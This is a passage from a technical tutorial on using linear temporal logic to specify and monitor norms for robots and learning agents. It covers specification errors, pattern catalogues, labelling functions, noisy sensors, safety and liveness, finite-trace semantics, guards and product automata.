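All four of the researchers' answers in the second row treated F as if it meant the first time something happens. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which says that the light is on at some step and off for ever afterwards, but allows it to have been on any number of times before. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). A designer who made the same mistake with "give exactly one warning" would allow a robot to give more than one. Fifteen students also made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues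 found it in a published robotics paper. The kitchen and office example goes wrong in the same way.

This table shows almost no confusion of U with W, but that was the most common error when people judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, with 40 cases among 728 answers. People who wrote formulas often misused U in other ways. For example, some wrote (G red) U ¬red, which cannot be true if the light starts on, because G red would then require it to stay on for ever.

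These error rates may not carry over to professional work. The students all took the same course with the same teacher at one university, and were told to check the grammar of their formulas but not the meaning. Software that shows example traces might have exposed some of the mistakes, but not all, since a designer who misunderstands a formula may also misjudge the examples. The spot checks also found misunderstandings behind correct answers. For example, someone who writes (p U q) ∧ F q for p U q has a correct formula, but probably thinks U does not require q to happen.

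Some mistakes came from the notation. The 2021 students used Electrum, a language that writes X as "after". In English, "after" joins two events, and some students used it that way. Electrum treated a space between two formulas as "and", so the result was a valid formula with the wrong meaning. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed to drop this use of spaces.

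### Ready-made patterns

One remedy is to give people tested formulas to fill in. Dwyer and colleagues argue for this using the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. The LTL formula for this rule contains five nested untils.

Their catalogue has eight patterns. Four concern how often something happens: never (absence), always (universality), at least once (existence), or a limited number of times (bounded existence, which covers the lift). The other four concern order: precedence, response, and versions of these two for chains of events. Each pattern also has a scope, the stretch of time over which it applies. Four of the scopes are the whole path, the time before an event, the time after one, and the time between two. The fifth, "after–until", resembles "between" but also applies if the closing event never comes.

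The difference between the last two scopes is again the difference between U and W. Take the rule "no phones during the exam". With the scope "between", it becomes

G((start ∧ F end) → (¬phone U end))

and with "after–until" it becomes

G(start → (¬phone W end))

If a fire alarm interrupts the exam and the exam never formally ends, a student who used a phone before the alarm has broken only the second rule.

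Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether eight patterns are enough. The specifications covered hardware, communication protocols, avionics, databases and other fields. They matched 511 of them, or 92%, to a pattern. Response accounted for 245, universality for 119 and absence for 85, together about 80% of the collection, while precedence accounted for only 26. Four fifths of the specifications applied to the whole path.

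The collection has 8 examples of a duty due at once, a variant of response in which the reaction must come at the next step. Another 41 examples require a response and forbid some other event in the meantime, as in "answer the request, and do not take another call first".

The 92% figure is probably a little inflated. The three researchers did the matching themselves, and 139 of the specifications came from them, their collaborators or their students after the catalogue existed. All 139 fitted, and without them the share is 89%, which is still high. About ten specifications were clearly wrong as written, and these counted as matches if the intention was clear and fitted a pattern.

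Menghi and colleagues built a similar catalogue for mobile robots. They collected 245 descriptions of what a robot should do from 306 papers in four leading robotics journals and conferences, and grouped the recurring problems into 22 patterns, such as patrolling an area or reacting at once to what the robot finds at a location. They tested the catalogue on 1,251 formal specifications from robotics software and publications, 1,229 of them in LTL. The patterns could produce 1,154 of the 1,251, again 92%. A user can describe a task in a restricted form of English built from the patterns, and the team's software generates the formula. The team also used the patterns to specify five tasks defined with two robot manufacturers. A planner turned these specifications into plans, which real robots carried out correctly.

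*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) extends this work to space robots. It keeps LTL, which earlier surveys found to be the most widely used logic for specifying autonomous robots. Few requirements in its data involved probabilities, which would require a different logic.

High coverage means that the patterns can express most of what people want to write, not that people who use them make fewer mistakes. Dwyer and colleagues believed that the patterns would reduce mistakes, but acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal, mostly from teaching, and that only experiments with human subjects could settle the question. Users also have to pick the right pattern from the catalogue, and someone who hasn't noticed that "between" and "after–until" differ can pick the wrong one.

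## What does the labelling function decide, and how can it fail?

Since a formula's truth depends only on the trace, two paths with the same trace satisfy the same formulas, however much their states differ.

Suppose the mess in s2 is sometimes just crumbs and sometimes crumbs with a wedding ring among them. These are really two states with the same label, {mess, vacuuming}, but vacuuming is harmful only in the one with the ring. If the robot can enter and leave them in the same ways, swapping one for the other on a path leaves the trace unchanged, so no formula can forbid only the state with the ring. The formula G ¬(mess ∧ vacuuming) would protect the ring, but only by forbidding all cleaning.

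A formula can still distinguish the two paths if their labels differ elsewhere on the trace. If a swallowed ring always jams the vacuum and there is a proposition "jammed", then G ¬jammed distinguishes them, but it is violated only after the ring is gone. Otherwise the designer has to add a proposition "ring", and the robot needs a way to detect whether it is true.

The labelling function also determines much of what a norm requires. The formula G ¬damage is the same whether "damage" covers every scratch or only broken chairs. Two robots with this formula but different labelling functions have different norms, and someone who checks only the formula will not see the difference.

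### Facts that depend on rules

A camera can detect that someone is taking wood from a forest, but whether this is deforestation depends on a rule. Philosophers call facts created by such rules institutional facts. The rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C".

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) uses counts-as rules in a simple computer game about a merchant who must be environmentally friendly. One rule makes picking up wood count as deforestation, and another makes deforestation count as not being environmentally friendly, so together they make picking up wood a violation.

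A designer can put such rules into the labelling function or into the formula. If they are in the labelling function, a program works out the plain labels, applies the rules and adds the resulting labels. "Deforestation" is then a label, and the norm is G ¬deforestation. If they are in the formula, the designer replaces "deforestation" with its definition. Both versions give the same verdict on every path, but rules kept outside the formula are easier to change. Neufeld and colleagues later add a rule that felling a tree also counts as deforestation, which makes the norm stricter without rewriting it.

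### A search through all the label sets

Neufeld and colleagues also automate the step from norms to a compliance specification. They write the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation whose rules can have exceptions. For example, the merchant may pick up wood if it is not carrying any. Their first algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take a set of atomic propositions and treat its members as the facts.
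2. Use a theorem prover to derive everything that is obligatory given these facts, the norms and the counts-as rules.
3. If something is obligatory but the prover cannot derive that it is true, mark the set as bad.
4. Do this for every possible set. Then, for each bad set, write a formula of the form G ¬(…) with the set's propositions in the brackets, and join these formulas with "and".

The rule "keep the warning light on while vacuuming" uses two propositions, vacuuming and light, which give four label sets. Only {vacuuming} is bad. As printed, the method lists only the propositions that are true in the bad set, which gives G ¬vacuuming and forbids vacuuming even with the light on. The method must also list the negations of the propositions that are false in that set, which gives G ¬(vacuuming ∧ ¬light), or equivalently G(vacuuming → light). With this correction, the researchers' proof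 that the formula is true of exactly the compliant paths is valid, provided that the norms mention only labels and things that counts-as rules define from labels.

The search takes a lot of computation because n propositions have 2ⁿ subsets. The merchant's game has 29 propositions, covering what the merchant carries and what is in its own and the neighbouring cells, so there are about 537 million label sets. Many of them cannot occur, since a cell holds at most one resource, but the algorithm as written checks them all. The search has to run only once, before the agent starts training.

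### Actions leave no label

This algorithm goes wrong when norms mention actions. For example, a driver must stop at a red light. "Red light" is a label, but stopping is an action. The prover can derive that stopping is obligatory but not that the driver stops, so the algorithm marks the state as bad even if the driver is about to stop. It makes the opposite mistake with a ban on drinking while driving, because it accepts a state in which someone is driving even though the driver can break the rule there by taking a drink.

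A path lists states but not the actions between them, so no formula can permit one action and forbid another if both lead from the same state to the same next state.

The second algorithm therefore describes each action by a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds after it. For every label set and every action, it adds the action to the facts and runs the prover again. If the set was bad but the action fulfils every obligation, the algorithm takes the set off the bad list and makes the action mandatory there. If the set was acceptable but the action leaves an obligation unfulfilled, it prohibits the action there. With Γ standing for the label set, the formulas are:

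- for a mandatory action, G(Γ → (before ∧ X after))
- for a prohibited action, G(Γ → ¬(before ∧ X after))

If "stop" is described as "red light now, stationary next", the first formula reduces to G(redLight → X stationary). A driver who brakes and a driver whose engine happens to stall both satisfy this formula.

### The environmentally friendly merchant

The merchant crosses a forest, divided into cells, to reach a market. It can fell a tree, which leaves wood in the cell, and then pick up the wood, which gives the cell the label "collected". It earns a reward for each of these actions and for delivering the wood.

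"Pick up wood" becomes "wood here now, collected next". With the exception for a merchant who carries no wood, the norm is

G((woodHere ∧ hasWood) → ¬(woodHere ∧ X collected))

This works because picking up the wood is the only way to get from the first condition to the second. The best route under this formula brings exactly one piece of wood to market. This matches the merchant's behaviour under an existing supervisor program, which filters out forbidden actions while the agent runs. But the merchant still fells trees whose wood it may not take, because felling earns a reward and does not yet count as deforestation.

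Once felling counts too, the algorithm has to encode it, as "tree here now, wood here next":

G((treeHere ∧ hasWood) → ¬(treeHere ∧ X woodHere))

Suppose the merchant is carrying wood, stands beside a tree, and wants to walk into a neighbouring cell where wood is lying. That move produces the same labels as felling the tree, so the formula forbids it, although the merchant would do no harm. Neufeld and colleagues raised this case as a possibility but did not test it. They also picked the compliant routes by hand, because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under development. The case study therefore shows what the formulas allow, but not whether an agent can learn to follow them.

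The ambiguity disappears if labels attach to steps instead of states. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use a labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^AP, which labels each combination of state, action and next state. In their mining example, a step gets the label "gold" when the robot digs in a cell that contains gold, but not when it just stands there. Similarly, "fell" could be a proposition about the merchant's steps, and the norm would be G(hasWood → ¬fell), where "hasWood" describes the start of the step.

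A designer can also keep the labels on states and record in each state the action that led to it. The norm then refers to the next state, as in G(hasWood → X ¬felled). Both remedies add propositions, and each new proposition doubles the number of label sets the first algorithm must check.

### When the labels are wrong

On a real robot, a program has to estimate the labels from cameras and other sensors, and it will make mistakes. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training agents on many LTL tasks, assumes access to the true labels and notes that most work of this kind does the same.

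A wrong label can produce a wrong verdict. One false "damage" makes G ¬damage permanently false, even if nothing is broken, while a missed "damage" hides a real violation. A false "pay" lets a restaurant customer leave without paying.

Missing information causes similar trouble. A monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports whether the system has satisfied a formula, violated it, or not yet done either. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat any proposition missing from a label as false. In their example, a rover inspecting barrels in a nuclear facility must not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. If the rover returns to base and the label contains no "gamma", the monitor reports a violation. But if the radiation sensor is broken, there could have been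 radiation, and the rover may not have broken the rule.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither is in the label, the monitor has no information about the original proposition. Designers can also specify which propositions a monitor cannot tell apart.

Correct labels can still be damaged on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four kinds of damage, and mention that messages from a Mars mission sometimes arrive out of order. The rules from the previous section show what each kind can do. All propositions are false after the steps shown.

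| Damage | What happened | What the monitor receives | Rule | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step is repeated | {stop}, {still} | {stop}, {stop}, {still} | G(stop → X still) | False alarm |
| A step is lost | { }, {damage}, { } | { }, { } | G ¬damage | Missed violation |
| Two steps change places | {pay}, {leave} | {leave}, {pay} | ¬leave W pay | False alarm |
| A label is corrupted | {request}, { } | {request}, {answer} | G(request → F answer) | Missed violation |

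Repeated steps can affect only formulas that contain X, because the other operators depend on the order of the labels and not on how long each one lasts.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot never damages anything, but its detector wrongly reports "damage" with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of other steps. The probability of n steps without an error is 0.999ⁿ, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation of G ¬damage within n steps with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

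| Steps | Probability of a false violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

At one step per second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. To keep the probability of a false violation below 5% over that time, the detector would have to average at most about one error per 195,000 steps.

Over an infinite run, a false violation has probability 1. Rules with "eventually" can have the opposite problem, where a violated rule appears satisfied. The rule "clean up every mess" is equivalent to G F ¬mess, as shown earlier. If the detector overlooks a mess at a fixed rate, however low, and the errors are independent, then with probability 1 it reports a clean floor infinitely often. The recorded trace then satisfies the rule even if the robot never cleans anything.

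Rare events make matters worse, because most reports of them may be false. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot looking for coffee machines, which stand in 2 of the 108 cells of an office. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. If the sensor reports a machine, the probability that there is one is

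(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the reports are therefore false. If the same sensor were used to detect damage that occurs once in a thousand steps, only 9% of its reports would be true.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If errors were instead completely correlated, the detector might have a 0.001 probability of being faulty for the whole run and otherwise make no errors. The probability of a false violation would then be 0.001, however long the run lasted. Real errors are usually partly correlated, since a camera that mistakes a shadow for a scratch will probably do so again in the same place.

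### Agents that act on uncertain labels

Wrong labels also affect what an agent learns to do. Li and colleagues trained simulated agents with reward machines, which are automata that keep track of an agent's progress on a task and give out rewards accordingly. Some variants of LTL can be translated into them. The agents didn't have access to the true labels, so they had to estimate the state of the automaton in one of three ways:

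- **Best guess:** treat the most likely label as true.
- **Independent updates:** keep a probability for each state of the automaton and treat every new label as fresh evidence.
- **Whole history:** estimate the state of the automaton directly from everything observed so far, allowing for the fact that repeated observations may share the same error.

The table shows what the agents learned in three of the four environments.

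| Environment | Best guess | Independent updates | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and deliver it | Digs up worthless pyrite and delivers that | Digs in the same places repeatedly | Tries several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure that three kitchen chores are done | Goes in and does them | Stays outside | Goes in and does them |

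The agent at the traffic light has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it drives in reverse. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the best guess is always that the agent has not broken the rule. The agent received the true penalty during training, but only when it returned home. Li and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the agent's inability to represent its uncertainty about whether it had run a red light.

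Independent updates solve that problem but fail in the kitchen example. Each chore has a one in three chance of already being done, and the agent can't see which are done until it goes in. While it waits outside, it counts that chance again at every step, so after t steps it puts the probability that a given chore is done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, but after ten steps this probability is 98%, and the agent has no reason to go in.

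In all four environments, using the whole history gave results close to those of an agent that had the true labels. In each of the three larger environments, the researchers used 2,000 episodes of random behaviour to train neural networks to make the estimates, and they averaged the agents' results over eight runs. However, each network is specific to one task, and a violation that rarely occurs in the training data may be hard to learn.

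Parac and colleagues dealt with a harder problem, in which the agent also has to learn the reward machine. They tested sensors that were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. In most tests, only the sensor for the first thing the agent had to find was noisy. Their method, which took account of the noise, nearly matched agents given a correct, handwritten machine, except on the hardest office task at 0.8. An earlier method that treated every label as correct did much worse when there was noise.

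With 80% reliable sensors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did less well with four, and mostly failed with five. The researchers explain that successful runs without a labelling error become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

They also replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The eight classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.95 for the mail to 0.59 for the places the agent had to avoid, which were the task's only prohibition. Even agents with the correct reward machine did not learn to do the task optimally.

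Accepting only high-probability labels does not solve the problem. In another test with 80% reliable sensors, Parac and colleagues accepted a label only if its probability exceeded 0.9. No label reached that level, so the agent learned nothing. A monitor for G ¬damage with the same threshold would never report a violation.

Both methods need reliable information from outside the labels. Li and colleagues provide the true rewards during training, and their networks learn from the true states of the automaton. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows whether the task has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a human supervisor reports it. This information may not be available for a norm whose violations people find hard to recognise.

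## Why are the sequences infinite when every agent stops?

Even with perfect labels, an observer sees only finitely many of them, because every robot eventually stops. LTL formulas are nevertheless about infinite sequences.

One reason is that any end time would be arbitrary. Suppose "clean up every mess" covered only the time before 6 pm. A robot that found a mess at 5.59 and cleared it at 6.01 would break the rule, but it would have complied if the designer had picked 6.05.

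The other reason is that finite sequences remove the difference between "again and again" (G F p) and "from some point on" (F G p). Both mean only that p is true at the last step. G F p requires p to be true at or after every position, which holds exactly when p is true at the last step. F G p requires p to stay true from some position to the end. This also requires p to be true at the last step, and that is enough because the last step can itself be that position.

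On the infinite example path, G F ¬mess is true and F G ¬mess is false. If the path is finite, both are true when it ends at s3, where the floor is clean, and both are false when it ends one step later, at s1. Some norms become impossible to satisfy on a finite sequence. A robot that patrols two rooms forever satisfies G F kitchen ∧ G F office on an infinite sequence, but on a finite one the formula requires it to be in both rooms at the last step.

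Infinite sequences can describe an agent that stops. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) make a finite run infinite by repeating its final state for ever. If someone switches the small robot off in s3, its path repeats s3 for ever and satisfies the cleaning rule. Switching it off in s1 produces a path that violates the rule, because the mess stays for ever.

### Safety and liveness

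Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider defined these formally by treating a property P as a set of infinite sequences, such as the set of traces that satisfy a formula.

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has a continuation in P.

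In symbols, let σ be an infinite sequence, σᵢ its first i steps, α a finite beginning and β an infinite continuation:

- Safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

G ¬damage is a safety property, since nothing that happens after the first damage can make the formula true. F docked is a liveness property, since the robot might still dock no matter what has happened so far. The cleaning rule, G(mess → F ¬mess), is also a liveness property, because any beginning can be followed by a floor that is clean forever.

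The continuations include some that a particular robot could never produce. For example, F docked is still a liveness property if the robot has lost its wheels, even though the robot can no longer satisfy it.

The operators in a formula do not reliably show whether it expresses a safety or a liveness property. Neufeld and colleagues call the formulas without "until" (U) the safety fragment of LTL, but F docked contains no U and expresses a liveness property. Conversely, ¬leave W pay expresses a safety property, even though W is defined with U. The slip does not affect their algorithms, which produce only formulas that use G and X and express safety properties.

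Some properties, such as mess U vacuuming, are neither safety nor liveness properties. If the mess vanishes before the robot starts vacuuming, no continuation can make the formula true, so it isn't a liveness property. If the robot stands beside the mess forever, the formula is false, but the robot could have started vacuuming after any finite number of steps, so it isn't a safety property either. The formula p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, where p W q is a safety property and F q is a liveness property.

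Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea is simple:

1. Let S be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P. S contains P. It is a safety property, because a sequence outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every continuation of that beginning is outside S too.
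2. Let L be the set of all sequences except those that are in S but not in P. The sequences in both S and L are then exactly those in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S, and so they are in L.

For mess U vacuuming, S is mess W vacuuming. The sequences in S but not in P are those in which the mess stays for ever and the robot never vacuums, so L is F(¬mess ∨ vacuuming). This is weaker than F vacuuming, but combining either formula with S gives the original property.

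The distinction matters when a designer joins several norms with "and". A list of safety norms always gives a safety property, but a list of liveness norms need not give a liveness property. F G docked and F G ¬docked are both liveness properties, and no sequence satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider even show that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, G ¬damage is equivalent to

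(G ¬damage ∨ F G docked) ∧ (G ¬damage ∨ F G ¬docked)

A robot that has broken a chair can still satisfy either half, by staying docked or undocked from some point on, but not both. A designer who checks norms one at a time may therefore find that the agent can always still satisfy each of them, but miss that it can no longer satisfy them all.

### What an observer can conclude

A monitor's three possible verdicts, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call true, false and inconclusive, depend on how the observation so far could continue:

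- **Violated:** no continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not.

The table gives the shortest observations that settle four norms.

| Formula | Violated after | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬damage | {damage} | never |
| F docked | never | {docked} |
| ¬leave W pay | {leave} | {pay} |
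| G(request → F answer) | never | never |

An observer can catch a robot damaging the furniture, but can never certify that it will not do so later. For F docked, which requires the robot to dock eventually, an observer can confirm compliance once the robot docks, but can never establish a violation, because the robot might still dock later.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on "Answer every request", because any finite observation, however long, can continue in a way that makes the formula true or in a way that makes it false. The formula is true if an answer follows at every later step, and false if one more request follows and then nothing for ever. The monitor can report that a request is still waiting for an answer, but not that the agent has broken the rule.

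A deadline in steps solves this problem. "Answer every request within two steps" is

G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ X X answer))

After {request}, { }, { } the norm is violated, whatever comes next. Every violation of the norm is certain after finitely many steps, so the formula expresses a safety property. The library rules from the earlier table differ in the same way. The library can show that a borrower missed the due date, but it can never show that someone broke the rule to return a book "however late".

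The designer has to choose the number of steps, and no choice reproduces the original rule. Suppose the agent takes one step to answer the first request, two for the second, three for the third, and so on. This agent satisfies G(request → F answer) but eventually breaks every version with a fixed limit.

### LTL on finite traces

Many agents have tasks with a natural end, such as delivering a parcel or, for a language-model agent, finishing a piece of office work. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which has the same grammar as LTL but evaluates formulas on finite traces. If "last" is the final position, two truth conditions change:

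- X p is true at position i exactly when i < last and p is true at i + 1.
- p U q has the same condition as before, except that the position j where q is true can be no later than last.

On a finite trace, F p means that p is true at some step from the current one to the last, and G p means that p is true at every such step. The formula ¬X true holds only at the last step, so it never holds on an infinite trace.

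The last step of a finite sequence has no successor, so X p and X ¬p are both false there. The law that ¬X p is equivalent to X ¬p therefore fails. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, add a "weak next" operator. Applied to p, it is short for ¬X ¬p and means that p is true at the next step if there is one. This formula is therefore always true at the last step.

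Norms about the next step usually need the weak next operator. A robot breaks the rule G(stop → X still) if someone calls "stop" at the last step, although it has no time to react. Similarly, the merchant's prohibition G(hasWood → X ¬felled) is false whenever the merchant is carrying wood at the end, even if it has never felled a tree. If weak next replaces X, both rules are automatically satisfied at the last step.

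G ¬damage and ¬leave W pay need no such repair, because they don't refer to a next step. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G(request → F answer) also keeps a useful meaning: every request gets an answer before the end. A request at the last step still violates the norm unless it is answered at that step.

The cleaning rule changes much more. G(mess → F ¬mess) is equivalent to G F ¬mess, which on a finite trace means only that the floor is clean at the last step. A robot can ignore every mess all day and comply by cleaning up just before it stops. Sometimes the designer does want a rule about only the last step. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives an example where the last step is the deadline by which reviewers must have evaluated all their submissions.

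Every norm is either satisfied or violated on a complete finite trace, including norms that an observer of an infinite run could never settle. But whether a norm is satisfied can depend on when the trace ends. An agent that controls its own shutdown could comply with the cleaning rule by waiting until someone else has cleaned the floor and then shutting down.

People sometimes apply ordinary LTL to finite traces by adding a step labelled {end} and repeating it forever. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) shows that this does not work in general. For instance, F ¬mess is false of the one-step trace {mess} but becomes true after the padding, because {end} doesn't contain "mess". The padding doesn't affect G(request → F answer), since it adds no requests. The paper also reports that typical specification patterns are very often unaffected, which may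 explain why people overlooked the problem.

De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper gives a way to translate any formula about finite sequences into one about infinite sequences. The translation adds a proposition, here called "running", which is true at the start and, once false, stays false. X p becomes X(running ∧ p), and p U q becomes p U (running ∧ q), with the same changes made inside p and q. F ¬mess becomes F(running ∧ ¬mess), so the robot can no longer satisfy it by shutting down.

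### Guards that prevent violations

A monitor reports a violation after it happens. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies how to prevent violations with guards, which work much like the shields used in reinforcement learning. A guard is a function that takes the history so far and returns the set of states that may come next, which is never empty. A guard enforces a norm if every path it permits complies, and enforces it perfectly if it also permits every compliant path.

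How far ahead a guard must check depends on the system. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor is one-way, and the robot is bound to break something three steps into it. The right corridor is harmless. A guard that checks only two steps ahead permits the left corridor. One step later it detects the damage, but the robot can't turn back. A guard that checks three steps ahead keeps the robot out of the left corridor.

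For G ¬damage, a lookahead as long as the number of states is enough. A path with that many steps must visit some state twice, so if it contains no damage, the robot can repeat the loop forever. Alternatively, the designer can list in advance every state where damage occurs or is unavoidable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on the list, which enforces the norm perfectly if the robot doesn't start in a listed state.

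Alechina and colleagues claim that such a list also works for norms like G(stop → X still). But a state in which the robot is rolling breaks this norm only if someone has just called "stop", so the guard must check the current state as well as the next one.

Liveness norms are harder to enforce. Suppose a robot must eventually dock (F docked), and can either go to its dock or stand still. A guard that permits every compliant path has to let the robot dock after any number of steps, so it must permit standing still at every step. The robot can then stand still for ever. A guard therefore cannot enforce F docked perfectly. It can only impose a deadline, which rules out the compliant paths on which the robot docks later.

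Alechina and colleagues state that a guard with enough lookahead enforces liveness norms, though not perfectly. But the guard they define can fail because it restarts its lookahead count at every step. Suppose the robot starts two steps from its dock, and the guard permits a step if the robot could still dock within two steps, counting that one. The robot takes one step towards the dock and then stands still. The guard allows this because the robot could dock at the next step. The same is true at every later step, so the robot may never dock. The guard needs a deadline that stays fixed as the robot moves.

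The results also assume that the guard has a correct model of everything the system can do, remembers the whole past and can block any transition. A guard for the small robot could stop it from vacuuming at all, but could not block just the one in five attempts that fail.

### Weak and strong compliance

An agent that has no permitted action left can refuse to continue. Whether this counts as compliance depends on the definition. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, consider an agent that adopts new norms while it is running. At each step it chooses as follows:

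1. If an action that it would have chosen anyway complies with the norms, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, it takes any other possible action that complies.
3. If no possible action complies, it performs "stop", which means that it aborts.

"Stop" is different from "wait", which also leaves the agent's surroundings unchanged but is an ordinary action that can comply with the norms.

An agent weakly complies if every step other than "stop" obeys the norms. Every agent that chooses in this way weakly complies with every set of norms, because it aborts whenever it would otherwise break one. An agent strongly complies if every step on every trace obeys the norms and there is at least one such trace.

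Van Riemsdijk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a care robot. The family wants it to leave the patient's room as soon as they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device as soon as she asks. In LTL, these norms are G(family → X leave) and G(requestHold → X hold). If the family comes in just as the physician asks for help, the robot cannot obey both norms, because it can perform only one action at a time. If it aborts, it weakly complies, although neither the family nor the physician wanted that. It does not strongly comply, so the example proves that not every agent can strongly comply with every set of norms.

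They also prove that an agent strongly complies exactly when none of its traces contains a state in conflict. A state is in conflict if every way of continuing runs into at least one of these problems:

- The norms require an action that the agent cannot perform.
- The norms both require and forbid the same action.
- The norms require two different actions at once.

Some sets of norms are safe for every agent. If the norms only forbid actions at the next step, the agent can always wait. Duties to act at the next step are safe if the agent can perform the required action whenever a duty applies and no two duties ever apply at once. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since an agent may never reach a state where its duties clash. But the agent in this framework chooses each action without looking further ahead, so it may enter such a state even when it could have avoided it.

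Rules of the form "do a before b" are also safe, because the agent can comply by waiting for ever and doing neither. This works only if the agent can wait, which a car at speed can't. It also works only if no norm requires something to happen "eventually", and the norms that van Riemsdijk and colleagues consider don't. A rescue robot that must report a room before leaving it can always comply by staying where it is. If it must also leave eventually, it can comply only if it can get out.

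## How does an agent choose actions that satisfy a formula?

A robot starts in a corridor, c, that leads to two rooms, A and B. From the corridor it can enter either room, and from a room it can only return to the corridor. The norm is "visit A first, then B at some time":

(¬B U A) ∧ F B

Here A and B are also atomic propositions, each true when the robot is in that room.

Suppose the robot chooses based only on its current state. Each time it is in the corridor, it enters A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. To comply, it must enter A first and B later. If x is below 1, it eventually enters B with probability 1, so it complies with probability x, the chance that it enters A first. If x equals 1, it never enters B and complies with probability 0. No policy of this kind is best, because for any x below 1 there is a higher x that is still below 1. A high x also makes the robot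 slow. At x = 0.99, after first entering A, it takes 100 more room entries on average to reach B.

The corridor is the same state before and after the robot visits A, so the robot has to remember whether it has been to A. The standard method uses the formula to determine what an agent must remember.

### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton has a finite set of states and reads a trace one label set at a time, moving between its states according to fixed rules. The automaton for the corridor norm has four:

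- **q0:** the robot has visited neither room. The automaton stays here while the label is empty, moves to q1 on {A} and to q3 on {B}.
- **q1:** the robot has visited A and still has to visit B. The automaton moves to q2 when the label contains B.
- **q2:** the robot has satisfied the norm. The automaton stays here for ever.
- **q3:** the robot entered B first and has broken the norm. The automaton stays here for ever.

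These states come from the unfolding laws. Each one stands for what the rest of the path must satisfy: the whole formula in q0, F B in q1, "true" in q2 and "false" in q3.

An infinite trace has no last step at which to check the automaton's state, so the automaton needs another test for acceptance. With Büchi acceptance, the designer marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. In the corridor example, only q2 is accepting. For the cleaning rule, G F ¬mess, two states are enough. The automaton is in "clean" if the latest label had no mess and in "dirty" if it did, and only "clean" is accepting.

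Rabin acceptance uses pairs of state sets, and the two sets in each pair are called Fin and Inf. The automaton accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. An automaton with the same two states can recognize the traces that satisfy F G ¬mess, with "dirty" in Fin and "clean" in Inf.

No Büchi automaton can recognize F G ¬mess if it is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the next label determine its next state. A nondeterministic one can, by guessing when the last mess has gone and rejecting if another appears. But whether a guess is right may depend on chance events still to come, so planners often use deterministic Rabin automata, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do for their vacuum cleaner. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes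 another option, in which a Büchi automaton's guesses become extra actions for the agent to choose. This works only for certain automata.

### Running the automaton beside the robot

The next step combines the labelled MDP with the automaton. A state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's state and q is the automaton's. When the robot moves to s′, the automaton reads L(s′) and moves too. If δ is the automaton's transition rule, then

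T×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The corridor example has three robot states and four automaton states, which make twelve pairs. The robot can reach nine of them:

| Automaton state | Corridor | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, neither visited | (c, q0), the start | unreachable | unreachable |
| q1, B still to come | (c, q1) | (A, q1) | unreachable |
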